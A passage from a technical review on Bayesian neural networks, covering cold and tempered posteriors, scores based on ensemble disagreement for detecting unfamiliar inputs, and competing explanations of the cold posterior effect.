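A researcher can therefore reach every cold posterior without tempering the prior, but only by tuning the prior variance as well as β. For example, to reproduce a sampling experiment run at T = 0.01 with an N(0, 1) prior, a researcher using variational inference would have to set β = 0.01 and cut the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 0.1.

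The correspondence is less convenient with other priors, because the power changes the prior's shape as well as its width. For example, the density of a Cauchy prior falls off only as 1/w², which allows occasional very large weights. At T = 0.5 the density falls off as 1/w⁴, which makes large weights much rarer. At T = 2 it falls off as 1/|w|, which is too slow for the total probability to be finite, so no matching prior exists. Odgers and colleagues note that Gaussian priors are an exception because they let a cold posterior fit so neatly into the usual variational objective.

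### Tempering as an assumption about noise

For regression with Gaussian noise, counting each example ten times can be interpreted as assuming less noise, even though the copies contain no new information. Raising a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance σ² to the power 1/β gives, up to a constant, a Gaussian likelihood with noise variance βσ². As Zhang and Randrianarisoa point out, the tempered posterior is therefore the exact Bayes posterior for a model with a different noise level. In the example, β = 0.1 gives correct inference for someone who believes that each measurement has a variance of 0.1. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as a likelihood with lower aleatoric uncertainty.

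Someone who held that belief would also use it to predict, so the predicted variance of an eleventh measurement would be 0.0099 + 0.1, or about 0.11. If the program tempers the likelihood only during training and predicts with the original noise level, the predicted variance is 0.0099 + 1, or about 1.01. Aitchison points out that the standard set-up has the same mismatch for classifiers, because predictions still use the original likelihood.

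Classification has no noise variance to adjust, and raising its likelihood to a power does not produce a proper likelihood. If a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.8 and "dog" 0.2, setting β = 0.5 squares these to 0.64 and 0.04, which sum to 0.68 instead of 1. Aitchison interprets the missing 0.32 as the probability that two independent labellers disagree, and uses this interpretation to explain why cooling often improves predictions, though other explanations exist.

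### The same β can mean different things

A value of β can be interpreted only if we know whether the program sums or averages the loss. If it sums the loss over the n training examples, the Bayes value is 1. If it averages the loss, the complexity term must also be divided by n, so the Bayes value is 1/n. The minibatch size doesn't change this. In the notation of Wenzel and colleagues, the log-prior has a factor of 1/n however many examples the loss is averaged over.

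Huang and colleagues trained a Bayesian classifier on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with β = 0.00035, 45,000 training examples and minibatches of 128. The effect of this β depends on whether the loss is summed or averaged over the examples. If the loss is summed, each example counts 1/0.00035, or about 2,857, times. If it is averaged, the Bayes value would be 1/45,000, or about 0.000022, and 0.00035 is about 16 times larger. The whole training set would then carry the weight of only about 2,857 examples, and many papers would call the result a warm posterior.

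Programs also differ in whether they give each minibatch all of the complexity term or only its share, B/n for a minibatch of size B. The combinations give four possible meanings for the same published number:

| Loss for one minibatch | Factor on the complexity term | Equivalent β for a summed loss | Times each example counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over 128 examples | β × 128/45,000 | 0.00035 | 2,857 |
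| Average over 128 examples | β × 128/45,000 | 0.045 | 22 |
| Sum over 128 examples | β | 0.12 | 8 |
| Average over 128 examples | β | 15.75 | 0.06 |

The formulas of Huang and colleagues sum the loss, which supports the first row. So does the algorithm for an earlier version of the method in *Calibration-Aware Bayesian Learning* (Huang, Park and Simeone, 2023), which also sums the loss and gives each minibatch its share of the complexity term. But the CIFAR-100 experiments use PyTorch, whose standard cross-entropy function averages over the minibatch by default. It is unclear from the published description whether the released code sums or averages the loss.

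The last row is the least plausible of the four. Huang and colleagues used a prior variance of 0.001, so the prior would pull on the means as strongly as a weight decay of 15.75/(45,000 × 0.001) = 0.35 on the average loss. That is about 700 times a typical setting of 0.0005 for image classifiers, and it would be surprising for a network trained this way to be slightly more accurate than an ordinary one, as theirs was. It is uncertain how far below 1 the equivalent β was, so anyone who wants to use 0.00035 in another program should first check that program's loss function.

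Such accidents have affected published results. Wenzel and colleagues found that coding errors had made two samplers run at temperatures of about 1/√n. For 50,000 examples, that is T = 0.0045, equivalent to counting each example more than 200 times. It is also not always clear what n should be. Image classifiers usually train on randomly flipped and cropped copies of each photograph, and some researchers count these copies as extra data. Wenzel and colleagues attribute a temperature of 1/5 in one paper, and complexity weights of 1/5 and 1/10 in another, to this practice. Their analysis of training on such copies suggests that n should remain the number of original examples.

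### Other coefficients and temperatures

The complexity weight β multiplies the total complexity term. Splitting that term among minibatches, equally or not, does not change the objective as long as the shares add up to the full term over one pass through the data.

KL warm-up starts the coefficient near zero and raises it to its final value early in training. This lets the means fit the data before the complexity term pulls the distributions towards the prior. Despite its name, KL warm-up is unrelated to warm posteriors. Once the coefficient reaches its final value, the objective is the same as without warm-up, although training may have reached a different local minimum. If training stops while the coefficient is still rising, the last value it reached defines the objective.

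Temperature scaling, the best-known use of "temperature" in work on calibration, is applied after training. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. *Beyond temperature scaling* describes the method as multiplying the logits by a single learned factor, which is the same as dividing them by a temperature. With logits of 2 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the probability of "cat" is 0.88. Dividing both logits by 2 lowers it to 0.73. The order of the classes stays the same, so a single network's accuracy does not change.

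Dividing the logits by 0.5 is closely related to likelihood tempering at β = 0.5. Both square the class probabilities, but dividing the logits also rescales the results to add up to 1. The earlier 0.8 and 0.2 therefore become 0.94 and 0.06 when the logits are divided, and 0.64 and 0.04 under likelihood tempering. The size of the rescaling depends on the weights, so training with one method is not equivalent to training with the other.

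In a posterior ensemble, temperature scaling changes the confidence of each network but not which networks are in the ensemble. If every sampled network gives the same probabilities for an unfamiliar photograph, they will still agree after scaling. Changing β or T alters the distribution from which the networks are sampled, so it can change whether they disagree.

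## How do sampled networks become a score for unfamiliar inputs?

A detector has to reduce the ensemble's outputs to one number per input. Suppose we sample S networks from q and run them all on the same photograph. Network s returns a list of class probabilities p_s, and the average of the S lists, p̄, is the ensemble's prediction. Some scores use only p̄, while others depend on how far the individual lists are from it. Scores can also use the logits, which are the networks' outputs before the softmax turns them into probabilities.

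### Scores computed from probabilities

The simplest score is one minus the largest entry of p̄, which is one minus the ensemble's confidence. It ignores how the rest of the probability is divided, so averages of (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) get the same score. The predictive entropy distinguishes them:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ log p̄ₖ

It is 0.693 nats for the first average and 1.040 for the second. Both scores measure total uncertainty, aleatoric and epistemic together.

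To separate the two, one computes the entropy of each network's own prediction and averages the results. This average entropy is the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the predictive entropy leaves the mutual information (MI) between the label and the weights, which is the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

MI = H(p̄) − (1/S) Σₛ H(pₛ)

MI also equals the average KL divergence from the separate predictions to p̄, so it is zero only if all the networks make the same prediction. It measures how much we would expect to learn from the label about which network is right.

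The variance of the outputs is a more direct measure of disagreement. For each class k, it is the average squared difference between a network's probability and the ensemble's probability, p̄ₖ, and a detector can add up these variances over the classes. Toure and Stephens (2026) show in *Not Just How Much, But Where* that when the disagreement is small, MI is approximately the sum over classes of the variance divided by 2p̄ₖ.

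An example with two classes and two networks shows the differences. In pair A, one network gives (0.9, 0.1) and the other gives (0.1, 0.9). In pair B, both give (0.5, 0.5).

| Score | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the largest average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Average entropy | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| Mutual information | 0.368 | 0 |
| Variance of each class probability | 0.16 | 0 |

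Both pairs have the average (0.5, 0.5), so any score computed from p̄ alone is the same for both. According to the conjecture, an unfamiliar photograph should produce a pair like A, and a familiar but ambiguous one should produce a pair like B.

Variance can understate disagreement when a class's average probability is near 0 or 1. If the average is 0.01, the variance cannot exceed 0.0099, however much the networks disagree. Dividing the variance by the average probability, as in the approximation above, compensates for this. Toure and Stephens used the resulting sum to detect unfamiliar inputs on clinical and image benchmarks, where it had the highest AUROC of the scores they compared. They also found that the quality of the posterior approximation mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

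### From a score to a warning

Raina and Schmah propose setting the warning threshold with held-out familiar examples. For instance, one can sort the scores of 1,000 such examples and put the threshold just above the 950th to let 95% of familiar inputs pass. Unlike training a detector on outliers, this requires no unfamiliar examples.

A false alarm rate of 5% can be too high. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80 of them, it will also flag about 495 familiar ones, and only about one warning in seven will be correct.

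An early detector of this kind shows how both the threshold and the ensemble can cause problems. In *Efficient Variational Bayesian Neural Network Ensembles for Outlier Detection*, Pawlowski, Jaques and Glocker (2017) trained a small network on MNIST digits with Langevin dynamics. They kept a running mean and variance of each weight during training and sampled networks from the resulting Gaussian, which is a mean-field distribution but not the one that minimises the free energy. Their score was the sum of the KL divergences between each network's prediction and the average prediction, which is essentially S times the mutual information. They flagged an input if its score was more than three standard deviations above the mean score on a batch of training examples.

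When the unfamiliar data was notMNIST, a set of letters in various fonts, the detector caught most of the letters but also flagged many digits. Its threshold would flag only about 0.1% of familiar inputs if the scores were Gaussian, but disagreement scores cannot be negative and often have a long upper tail, so that rate is not guaranteed. Setting a threshold on training examples is also risky, because the networks have fitted those examples and may agree on them more than on new digits.

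Standard deep ensembles did best overall, which Pawlowski and colleagues attribute to the greater variety of their networks. The networks sampled from the Gaussian had disagreement scores of about 0.001 to 0.01, compared with 0.1 to 1 for the other methods. Small scores are not a problem in themselves, since detection depends on the order of the scores. But the sampled networks were so alike that averaging ten of them barely improved accuracy, which rose from 76.0% to 76.1%, while a standard ensemble improved from 80.7% to 87.0%. (All of these accuracies are low for MNIST, where even simple classifiers usually exceed 90%. With a different optimiser the gap narrowed to 94.1% against 94.9%, and standard ensembles still detected the letters best.)

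### What extra samples cost

The computation for each input grows in proportion to S, the number of sampled networks. Raina and Schmah used 500 networks and measured inference times of 0.03 to 0.12 seconds for their Bayesian scores, compared with 0.002 to 0.03 seconds for one ordinary network's scores. But a posterior ensemble can grow without more training. Deep ensembles usually have only five to ten members because each one requires a full training run, as Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) note in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

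The random error in the score falls in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of sampled networks, so halving it takes four times as many networks. A small ensemble also underestimates mutual information. The estimate cannot exceed log S, so five networks can give at most 1.61 nats, although ten classes allow up to 2.30. When the networks disagree only slightly, the estimate averages about (S − 1)/S of the true value, which makes it 20% too low with five networks and 0.2% too low with 500. This factor is about the same for every input, so it has little effect on the AUROC, but a threshold chosen with five networks will be too low for 500.

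### How the softmax hides disagreement

The softmax gives class k the probability exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where the z's are the logits. When one logit is far above the rest, the probabilities barely change as the logits vary, so large differences between the networks' logits can almost vanish in their probabilities.

Mutual information is large mainly when the networks disagree about which class is likely. Suppose one network gives the logits (5, 0) and another gives (10, 0). Their probabilities for the first class are 0.993 and 0.99995, and the mutual information is only 0.002 nats. If the logits are (−2.5, 0) and (2.5, 0), the first logits still differ by 5, but the probabilities are 0.076 and 0.924 and the mutual information is 0.425 nats, about 190 times as much.

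Mutual information can miss unfamiliar inputs because ReLU networks tend to become more confident as an input is scaled up, as Hein and colleagues proved. If the sampled networks favour the same class, their probabilities for that class all approach 1 and the mutual information approaches zero, even while their logits move further apart.

The softmax also removes any constant added to all the logits. The logits (2, 0) and (12, 10), for example, both give the first class a probability of 0.88. The training loss depends only on the probabilities, so the data do not determine the overall level of the logits. Scores based on logits therefore call for caution, because some of the variation in that level across the sampled networks may be meaningless.

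### Measuring disagreement between logits

Raina (2025), in *Logit Disagreement*, tested whether logits give a better measure of disagreement. The method takes the class that the ensemble predicts and reads off each network's logit for that class, replacing any negative value with a tiny positive one. Dividing each of the M logits by their sum gives shares η₁ to η_M, from which the disagreement score is

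D = 1 / Σᵢ ηᵢ²

D equals M if all the logits are equal, and is close to 1 if one network's logit is much larger than the rest. The score is low when the networks disagree, despite its name. For the logits 5 and 10 above, the shares are 1/3 and 2/3, and D is 1.8, below the maximum of 2. D would be 1.99998 if it used the two probabilities instead of the logits.

Raina trained mean-field networks with Bayes by Backprop on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and tested each against four unfamiliar datasets. For MNIST these were clothing, characters from many alphabets, Japanese characters and the notMNIST letters. For CIFAR-10 they were house numbers, CIFAR-100, photographs of scenes, and textures. Every score used 500 sampled networks. The averages over the four datasets were:

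| Score | MNIST: AUROC | MNIST: FPR@95 | CIFAR-10: AUROC | CIFAR-10: FPR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.961 | 21.7% | 0.930 | 43.2% |
| Predictive entropy | 0.980 | 11.0% | 0.941 | 36.6% |
| Logit disagreement | 0.978 | 11.1% | 0.942 | 30.0% |

Logit disagreement detected unfamiliar images better than mutual information did. The percentage of clothing images that passed as digits fell from 28.6% to 8.7%. The hardest dataset was CIFAR-100, where 44.4% of images still passed as CIFAR-10 photographs. Two related scores, the entropy of the shares and the standard deviation of the logarithms of the logits, gave almost the same results.

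Predictive entropy also beat mutual information, even though it mixes epistemic with aleatoric uncertainty. One likely reason is that MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain few ambiguous images, so the mixing does little harm. But Raina cites earlier work in which half of the familiar images were deliberately ambiguous digits, and the entropy of ordinary networks no longer separated digits from clothing well. A score that ignores aleatoric uncertainty should do better on such data, but Raina did not test this.

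It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from disagreement. D equals M/(1 + c²), where c is the standard deviation of the logits divided by their mean, so an input can get a low D because the networks disagree or because their average logit is low. A low maximum logit is a well-known sign of an unfamiliar input, even in a single network.

For the CIFAR-10 results, Raina multiplied the standard deviations in the last layer by 100 before sampling to make the networks vary more. The resulting ensemble no longer came from the distribution that training had produced, so its results are weak evidence of how well that distribution detects unfamiliar inputs. All the results use a coefficient of 0.1 on the complexity term, so they cannot show how β affects the scores.

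### Small training sets

Raina and Schmah compared five Bayesian scores with four from ordinary networks. Two of the Bayesian scores were predictive entropy and mutual information. The other three first average the logits over 500 sampled networks and then apply a standard score to the average:

- the maximum logit;
- the distance from the input's logits to those of its k-th nearest training example (k-NN);
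- a class-conditional version, k-NN+, which also rewards closeness to one class and distance from the others.

The four scores for ordinary networks were the same three plus the entropy of the softmax output. The unfamiliar datasets were those in *Logit Disagreement*. With 5,000 training examples, the average AUROCs were:

| Score | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Bayesian | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Bayesian |
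|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.794 | 0.956 | 0.905 | 0.912 |
| Mutual information | – | 0.953 | – | 0.687 |
| Maximum logit | 0.761 | 0.964 | 0.907 | 0.926 |
| k-NN | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.818 | 0.813 |
| k-NN+ | 0.940 | 0.964 | 0.903 | 0.909 |

The Bayesian version did better in seven of the eight direct comparisons. On MNIST, the improvements for the entropy and maximum logit scores were large. On CIFAR-10, where both kinds of network started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, no improvement exceeded 0.02.

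Better classification may explain some of the Bayesian network's AUROC advantage on MNIST. With 1,000 training examples, it was 95.2% accurate and the ordinary network was 88.3% accurate. But accuracy cannot easily explain the whole advantage, because with 5,000 examples the accuracies were 97.9% and 97.0% and the AUROC gap remained wide. The baseline is a bigger limitation, because Raina and Schmah compared 500 sampled networks with one ordinary network trained by maximum likelihood and did not include a deep ensemble.

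The best scores in this study also do not test the conjecture. Averaging the logits discards the disagreement between networks, so the success of the averaged maximum logit shows only that averaging helps. Mutual information is the only one of the five Bayesian scores that isolates disagreement, and on CIFAR-10 it performed worst of all. With textures as the unfamiliar inputs, its AUROC was 0.564, close to chance, while predictive entropy reached 0.969 with the same sampled networks.

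Raina and Schmah attribute mutual information's weaker results on CIFAR-10 to the prior. They used a single Gaussian for each weight on CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two Gaussians on MNIST, where mutual information did well. But *Logit Disagreement* used single Gaussians on both datasets, and mutual information reached average AUROCs of 0.961 and 0.930, so the shape of the prior is unlikely to be the whole explanation. That study had more training data, a larger network for CIFAR-10 and the hundredfold widening of the last layer, any of which might account for the difference between the two studies' results.

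### Does mutual information measure epistemic uncertainty?

Wimmer and colleagues argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Someone who knows nothing about the probability of the first of two classes might represent this by a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, which gives a mutual information of 0.19 nats. Someone else might know that the label is fully determined but not which label it is, so that half the networks give a probability of 0 and half give 1. The mutual information is then 0.69 nats, the maximum for two classes, although this person knows more. Wimmer and colleagues think that a measure of epistemic uncertainty should be highest for complete ignorance.

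They also object to treating the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, because it comes from networks that may themselves be wrong. When they trained classifiers on growing portions of CIFAR-10, the average entropy fell, although the photographs were no less noisy. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then tested them on irregular polygons. With a Laplace approximation, almost all the added uncertainty appeared as mutual information, but with a deep ensemble, the average entropy rose as well. A detector that used only mutual information would miss that rise, which may be another reason why predictive entropy often does better.

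Some researchers have proposed comparing the networks with one another instead of with their average. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, explains that the standard decomposition treats the ensemble average as the true posterior predictive, which is only an approximation for a finite ensemble. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) uses the expected KL divergence between two independently sampled networks, which is 0.879 nats for pair A. The objection about ignorance still applies, because this measure is 0.5 nats for the uniform distribution and infinite for the two opposed certainties.

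Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) raise a different criticism in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*. They show that if epistemic uncertainty is defined as the part that more data can remove, mutual information is only an estimate of it and can be very inaccurate, even in simple models with exact inference. They think mutual information better describes how much the next label would reveal about the weights, which would explain why it is useful for choosing which examples to label.

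Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information can contradict the definition of epistemic uncertainty as reducible. In one example, the label at location 1 depends on a hidden coin flip, and all the training data come from location 0, where the labels contain no information about the coin. The mutual information at location 1 stays at 0.693 nats however much data one collects at location 0, but a single label from location 1 would reduce it to zero. This is a problem for the definition, but detecting unfamiliar inputs requires the mutual information to stay high at location 1, because that location never appears in the training data.

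Young also derives a formula for separately trained models that fit their training data exactly, in which the variance of their predictions is proportional to the square of the scale of their initial random weights. This is a problem for detection because the amount of disagreement then depends on a training setting and not on how much the data leave unknown. The scale multiplies the variance at every input equally, so in this case changing it would change the right threshold but not the AUROC.

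Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply to the criticism of mutual information that uncertainty measures do not need axioms of their own, because they follow from the choice of loss. Suppose we draw labels from the sampled networks' own predictions and score the true probabilities p against them. With the logarithmic loss, the expected score is

KL(p̄ || p) + MI + average entropy

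With squared error, the middle term is the variance of the class probabilities, the measure that *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proposes. On this view, neither measure is wrong, because the choice of loss determines which one applies, and the logarithmic loss gives mutual information.

Mutual information measures how much the sampled networks disagree, but this does not show that disagreement reveals unfamiliar inputs. The term KL(p̄ || p) measures how far the ensemble's average prediction p̄ is from the true distribution p, so we cannot compute it from the networks alone. If every sampled network makes the same prediction for a dog, with probability 0.99 on "truck", the mutual information is zero and only the KL term reflects the mistake.

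## Why do colder posteriors often predict better?

If the prior and the likelihood are both correct, averaging over the Bayes posterior gives the best predictions one can expect, and any change to β or T should make them worse. In experiments with neural networks, however, predictions on new data are often best at some temperature T below 1. Wenzel and colleagues named this the cold posterior effect, and most later work on it starts from their two experiments.

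### The two experiments

The first experiment used ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10. The second used a CNN-LSTM on 20,000 training reviews from the film website IMDB. This network takes up to 100 words of a review and classifies the review as positive or negative. Every weight had the prior N(0, 1). At each temperature, Wenzel and colleagues used Langevin dynamics to sample 27 networks for the photographs and 7 for the reviews.

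At T = 1, the image ensemble had an accuracy of 88.2% and a cross-entropy of 0.358 per test photograph, or a typical probability of about 0.70 for the correct class. A single ordinary network reached 92.2% accuracy. Cooling the posterior below T = 0.1 improved both the accuracy and the cross-entropy. At T = 0.0001, the coldest setting, the ensemble still did better than both the T = 1 ensemble and the ordinary network. For the reviews, accuracy at T = 1 was 82.0%, and the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

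Cooling also improved two measures of uncertainty in both experiments, the ECE and the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which is coded as 1 for the right class and 0 for the others.

### Earlier signs of the effect

Wenzel and colleagues pointed out that many researchers had already cooled their posteriors, often without drawing attention to it. In variational inference, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used complexity weights of 1/2 and 1/10, Osawa and colleagues (2019) used 1/5 and 1/10, and Ashukha and colleagues (2020) used values from 0.00001 to 0.001. Bae and colleagues (2018) tuned the weight but did not report its value. Wenzel and colleagues knew of no published Bayesian neural network that performed well at T = 1.

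Baldock and Marzari (2019) had already measured test loss over a wide range of temperatures in *Bayesian Neural Networks at Finite Temperature*. They trained small networks on 50, 500 or 5,000 MNIST digits and sampled them with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. For an ordinary network, the best temperature was near 1 with the two smaller training sets and above 1 with the largest. A second network did best at the lowest temperatures. Its outputs were limited to between 0 and 1 before the softmax, so it could not give any digit a probability above 0.23, and cooling pushed its probabilities closer to that limit.

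These results are not direct evidence for or against the cold posterior effect. Baldock and Marzari tempered only the likelihood, and they averaged the losses of the separate networks instead of scoring the ensemble's average prediction. An ensemble can predict well even if its members have high losses, because their errors partly cancel.

### Is the sampler at fault?

A poor result at T = 1 might mean only that the sampler failed to reach the Bayes posterior. Wenzel and colleagues checked for this with two diagnostics from physics. Their version of Langevin dynamics gives each weight a momentum, and if the simulation is accurate, the size of the momenta matches the target temperature. The product of each weight and the gradient of U with respect to that weight should also average T.

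For the image classifier at T = 1, 98.9% of the momentum readings fell within their 99% range, and the second diagnostic gave 0.94 instead of 1. For the review classifier, the figures were 95.4% and 0.99. When Wenzel and colleagues switched off the shrinking step sizes and the separate scaling for each layer, the image classifier's figures worsened to 67.6% and 1.7. The diagnostics can therefore detect a bad simulation, but they cannot prove that a simulation is good, because a sampler that explores one peak of the posterior accurately and never finds the others could pass both.

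Other checks also failed to explain the effect. Cooling helped at every minibatch size from 32 to 256. Extrapolating to an infinitely large ensemble lowered the cross-entropy at T = 1 only to 0.341, still worse than that of the cold ensembles. On small networks with data drawn from the model, the sampler's results matched those of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and both methods did best at T = 1, as expected from theory.

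The effect also appears without any sampling of network weights. In *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) trained a Gaussian process, corresponding to an infinitely wide network, on 45,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. Temperatures below 1 again gave better accuracy and likelihood. Errors in approximating the posterior can still contribute, especially in variational inference, which the next section covers. But the Gaussian process results suggest that something is also wrong with the model or how it uses the data.

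### Data augmentation

Wenzel and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on flipped and cropped copies of the photographs, a common practice called data augmentation. When they turned augmentation off and replaced batch normalisation, a technique that makes each prediction depend on the rest of the minibatch, most of the benefit of cooling disappeared. Accuracy was 87.1% at T = 1 and 87.8% at the best temperature, and the cross-entropy was 0.39 at both. Izmailov and colleagues later used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and found no benefit from cooling without augmentation.

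One explanation is that data augmentation produces an improper likelihood. Training programs usually average the log-likelihood over the augmented copies of a photograph. Suppose a network gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for one copy and 0.4 for another, with "dog" as the only alternative. Averaging the logarithms and converting back to probabilities gives 0.60 for "cat" and 0.24 for "dog", which do not add up to 1.

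In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro, Fortuin and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by building augmentation into the model properly. One of their methods averages the probabilities over the copies, which gives 0.65 and 0.35 in the example, and another averages the logits. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with eight copies of each photograph. Cooling still improved predictions in three of the four versions of the model, so an improper likelihood cannot be the whole explanation. The fourth version, which averaged the logits over a fixed set of copies, was by far the worst of their models.

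Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022), in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification*, give a different reason why augmentation matters. If each photograph has K possible copies, the usual program in effect raises the likelihood of each copy to the power 1/K. If the network treated the copies as unrelated inputs, each would count as only 1/K of an example, as if β were K, and cooling to a temperature of 1/K would restore the lost weight. If the copies were all identical, their contributions would add up to one full example and augmentation would change nothing. Real crops and flips lie between these extremes, so a temperature of 1/K would usually overcorrect.

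Nabarro and colleagues also suggest that the effect may be absent without augmentation because the model is worse. Augmentation makes image classifiers more accurate, so a model that includes it is probably closer to the truth. They therefore think the behaviour of the model with augmentation is what needs explaining.

### Likelihoods that assume too much label noise

Human labellers rarely disagree about how to label a CIFAR-10 photograph. Adlam and colleagues argue that the usual models overestimate this disagreement, and that cooling the posterior corrects this.

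They demonstrated the idea with Gaussian process regression, where the posterior has an exact formula. They generated 100 data points with a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and used the correct prior, but varied the noise level the model assumed.

| Assumed noise (true value 0.1) | Best temperature |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | above 1 |

Since the inference was exact and the prior was correct, a wrong noise level is therefore enough to produce a cold posterior effect. In regression, one could correct the noise level directly, but in classification, the amount of label noise implied by a model depends indirectly on its prior and architecture.

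Kapoor and colleagues show how high the expected label noise can be. Suppose every possible list of class probabilities is equally plausible before we see a photograph's label. After one label, the expected probability of the labelled class is 2/(C + 1), where C is the number of classes, or about 2% with 100 classes. Likelihood tempering at β = 0.01 treats the label as 100 identical observations and raises the probability to 101/200, or 50.5%. Real networks can be much more confident than 2% at β = 1, because photographs share the same weights and the prior over weights does not make all class probabilities equally plausible.

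They also tested an alternative to cooling, the noisy Dirichlet model. (A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of probabilities.) It adds a prior that favours confident predictions on the training photographs, whichever class they belong to. In the example with 100 classes, setting the model's noise parameter to 0.01 gives the same 50.5% without tempering.

On CIFAR-10 with augmentation, a ResNet-18 with the standard likelihood was most accurate at T = 0.001. With the noisy Dirichlet model, accuracy was nearly constant across temperatures and close to its best at T = 1. This is the most direct evidence that wrong assumptions about label noise cause the effect in image classification. The noisy Dirichlet model replaces the choice of temperature with the choice of a noise parameter, but this parameter has the advantage of expressing a belief about the labels, which one can defend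 or dispute.

### Curated labels

Aitchison proposes a reason why benchmark labels are so clean. In his model, S people label each photograph independently, and the curators keep it only if all S agree. The probability that all S choose "cat" is the probability that one person does, raised to the power S. Raising the likelihood to this power is likelihood tempering with β = 1/S, and in his account it follows from how people collected the data.

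He tested the idea on galaxy images, each classified by about 50 volunteers. One dataset contained the galaxies on which the volunteers agreed most, and the other was a random selection. With 2,500 training images, cooling reduced the test error by a factor of about 3 on the first dataset but changed it by only about 20% on the second.

In the second test, he used 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with about 50 labels each. Cooling helped a lot when the network trained on one label per photograph, but very little when it trained on all 50. This result does not distinguish his theory well from the alternatives, because 50 labels make the likelihood about 50 times stronger, much as cooling does. In the third test, he replaced some CIFAR-10 labels with random ones. As the noise increased, cooling stopped helping and then made predictions worse. This fits both his theory and the broader view that ordinary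 models assume too much label noise.

Noci, Roth and colleagues (2021), in *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior*, found evidence against curation as the main cause. CIFAR-10 and the SVHN house numbers are both curated, yet without augmentation T = 1 was close to the best temperature for both. They also simulated curation, using trained networks as the labellers. Cooling helped only when they removed photographs with conflicting labels from the test set as well as the training set.

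This suggests that curation matters partly because it removes ambiguous photographs from the test set. Confident predictions score better on such a set, and a colder posterior is usually more confident. Anyone using a classifier on uncurated photographs should therefore not expect cooling to help as much as it does on a benchmark.

### Poor priors

A Gaussian prior on each weight also implies a prior over what the whole network does. When Wenzel and colleagues drew ResNet-20 networks from the N(0, 1) prior, a typical network assigned almost all CIFAR-10 photographs to the same few classes. This prior doesn't match what anyone believes about photographs before seeing the data.

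Changing the prior variance does not solve the problem by itself. Kapoor and colleagues note that tuning it can correct the odd behaviour of networks drawn from the prior, but Wenzel and colleagues tried variances from 0.001 to 10, and the best temperature was well below 1 for all of them. Other prior shapes have given mixed results. Fortuin and colleagues (2021) found that heavy-tailed priors reduce the cold posterior effect in some networks.

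Noci and colleagues tested the prior's effect by shrinking the training set. The prior has less influence as data accumulate, so a bad one should do the most harm when data are scarce. Cooling did not help on the full SVHN training set of about 73,000 images without augmentation. It did help on random subsets of 4,096 to 32,768 images, and it helped most on the smallest. They found the same pattern with two clusters of points best separated by a straight line. With 32 training points, the boundary between the classes was simpler at T = 0.01 than at T = 1.

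Noci and colleagues take this as strong evidence against the prior. They also argue that it counts against curation as the cause, since a random subset is as heavily curated as the full set and should have the same best temperature. But a likelihood that assumes too much label noise could cause a similar pattern, because a network that treats each label as noisy needs many similar images to become confident. The experiment shows that small datasets can produce the effect, but it does not fully separate the role of the prior from that of the likelihood.

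### Underfitting

The explanations so far could all work in the same way, by making the Bayes posterior fit the training data too loosely. Cooling always tightens the fit. For the Gibbs posterior with likelihood tempering, the average training loss changes with 1/β at the rate

d E_q[L] / d(1/β) = −Var_q(L)

where Var_q(L) is the variance of the loss across sampled networks. A variance cannot be negative, so the average loss can only fall as β falls. In the earlier example of two networks with losses of 1 and 2, the average loss is 1.27 at β = 1 and 1.12 at β = 0.5.

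Whether cooling improves predictions on new data depends on how well the posterior already fits. In *The Cold Posterior Effect Indicates Underfitting* (2024), Yijie Zhang and colleagues argue that a wrong prior or likelihood leads to the effect only if it makes the Bayes posterior underfit. If the posterior already fits closely enough, cooling makes it overfit. Baldock and Marzari saw this in their ordinary network, whose training loss approached zero at low temperatures while its test loss rose.

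Evidence from Aitchison fits this account. He lowered β while training a single network to find the highest point of the posterior, and found an even stronger benefit. Because there was no ensemble, the benefit must have come from weakening the prior relative to the data, not from making the sampled networks more alike.

When Wenzel and colleagues made simple networks deeper or wider, the best temperature fell, so the underfitting at T = 1 is not caused by networks being too small. A larger network can fit the data better, but it also has far more weight settings that fit only moderately well. At T = 1, these settings can hold most of the posterior probability because there are so many of them.

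Underfitting is more a diagnosis than a cause, because identifying it does not show whether to change the prior, the likelihood or the augmentation. A practical test is to compare the training loss of networks sampled at T = 1 with that of an ordinary network. If the sampled networks' loss is much higher, cooling may well help. If it is already close to zero, cooling can improve little by reducing underfitting.

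### Current disagreement

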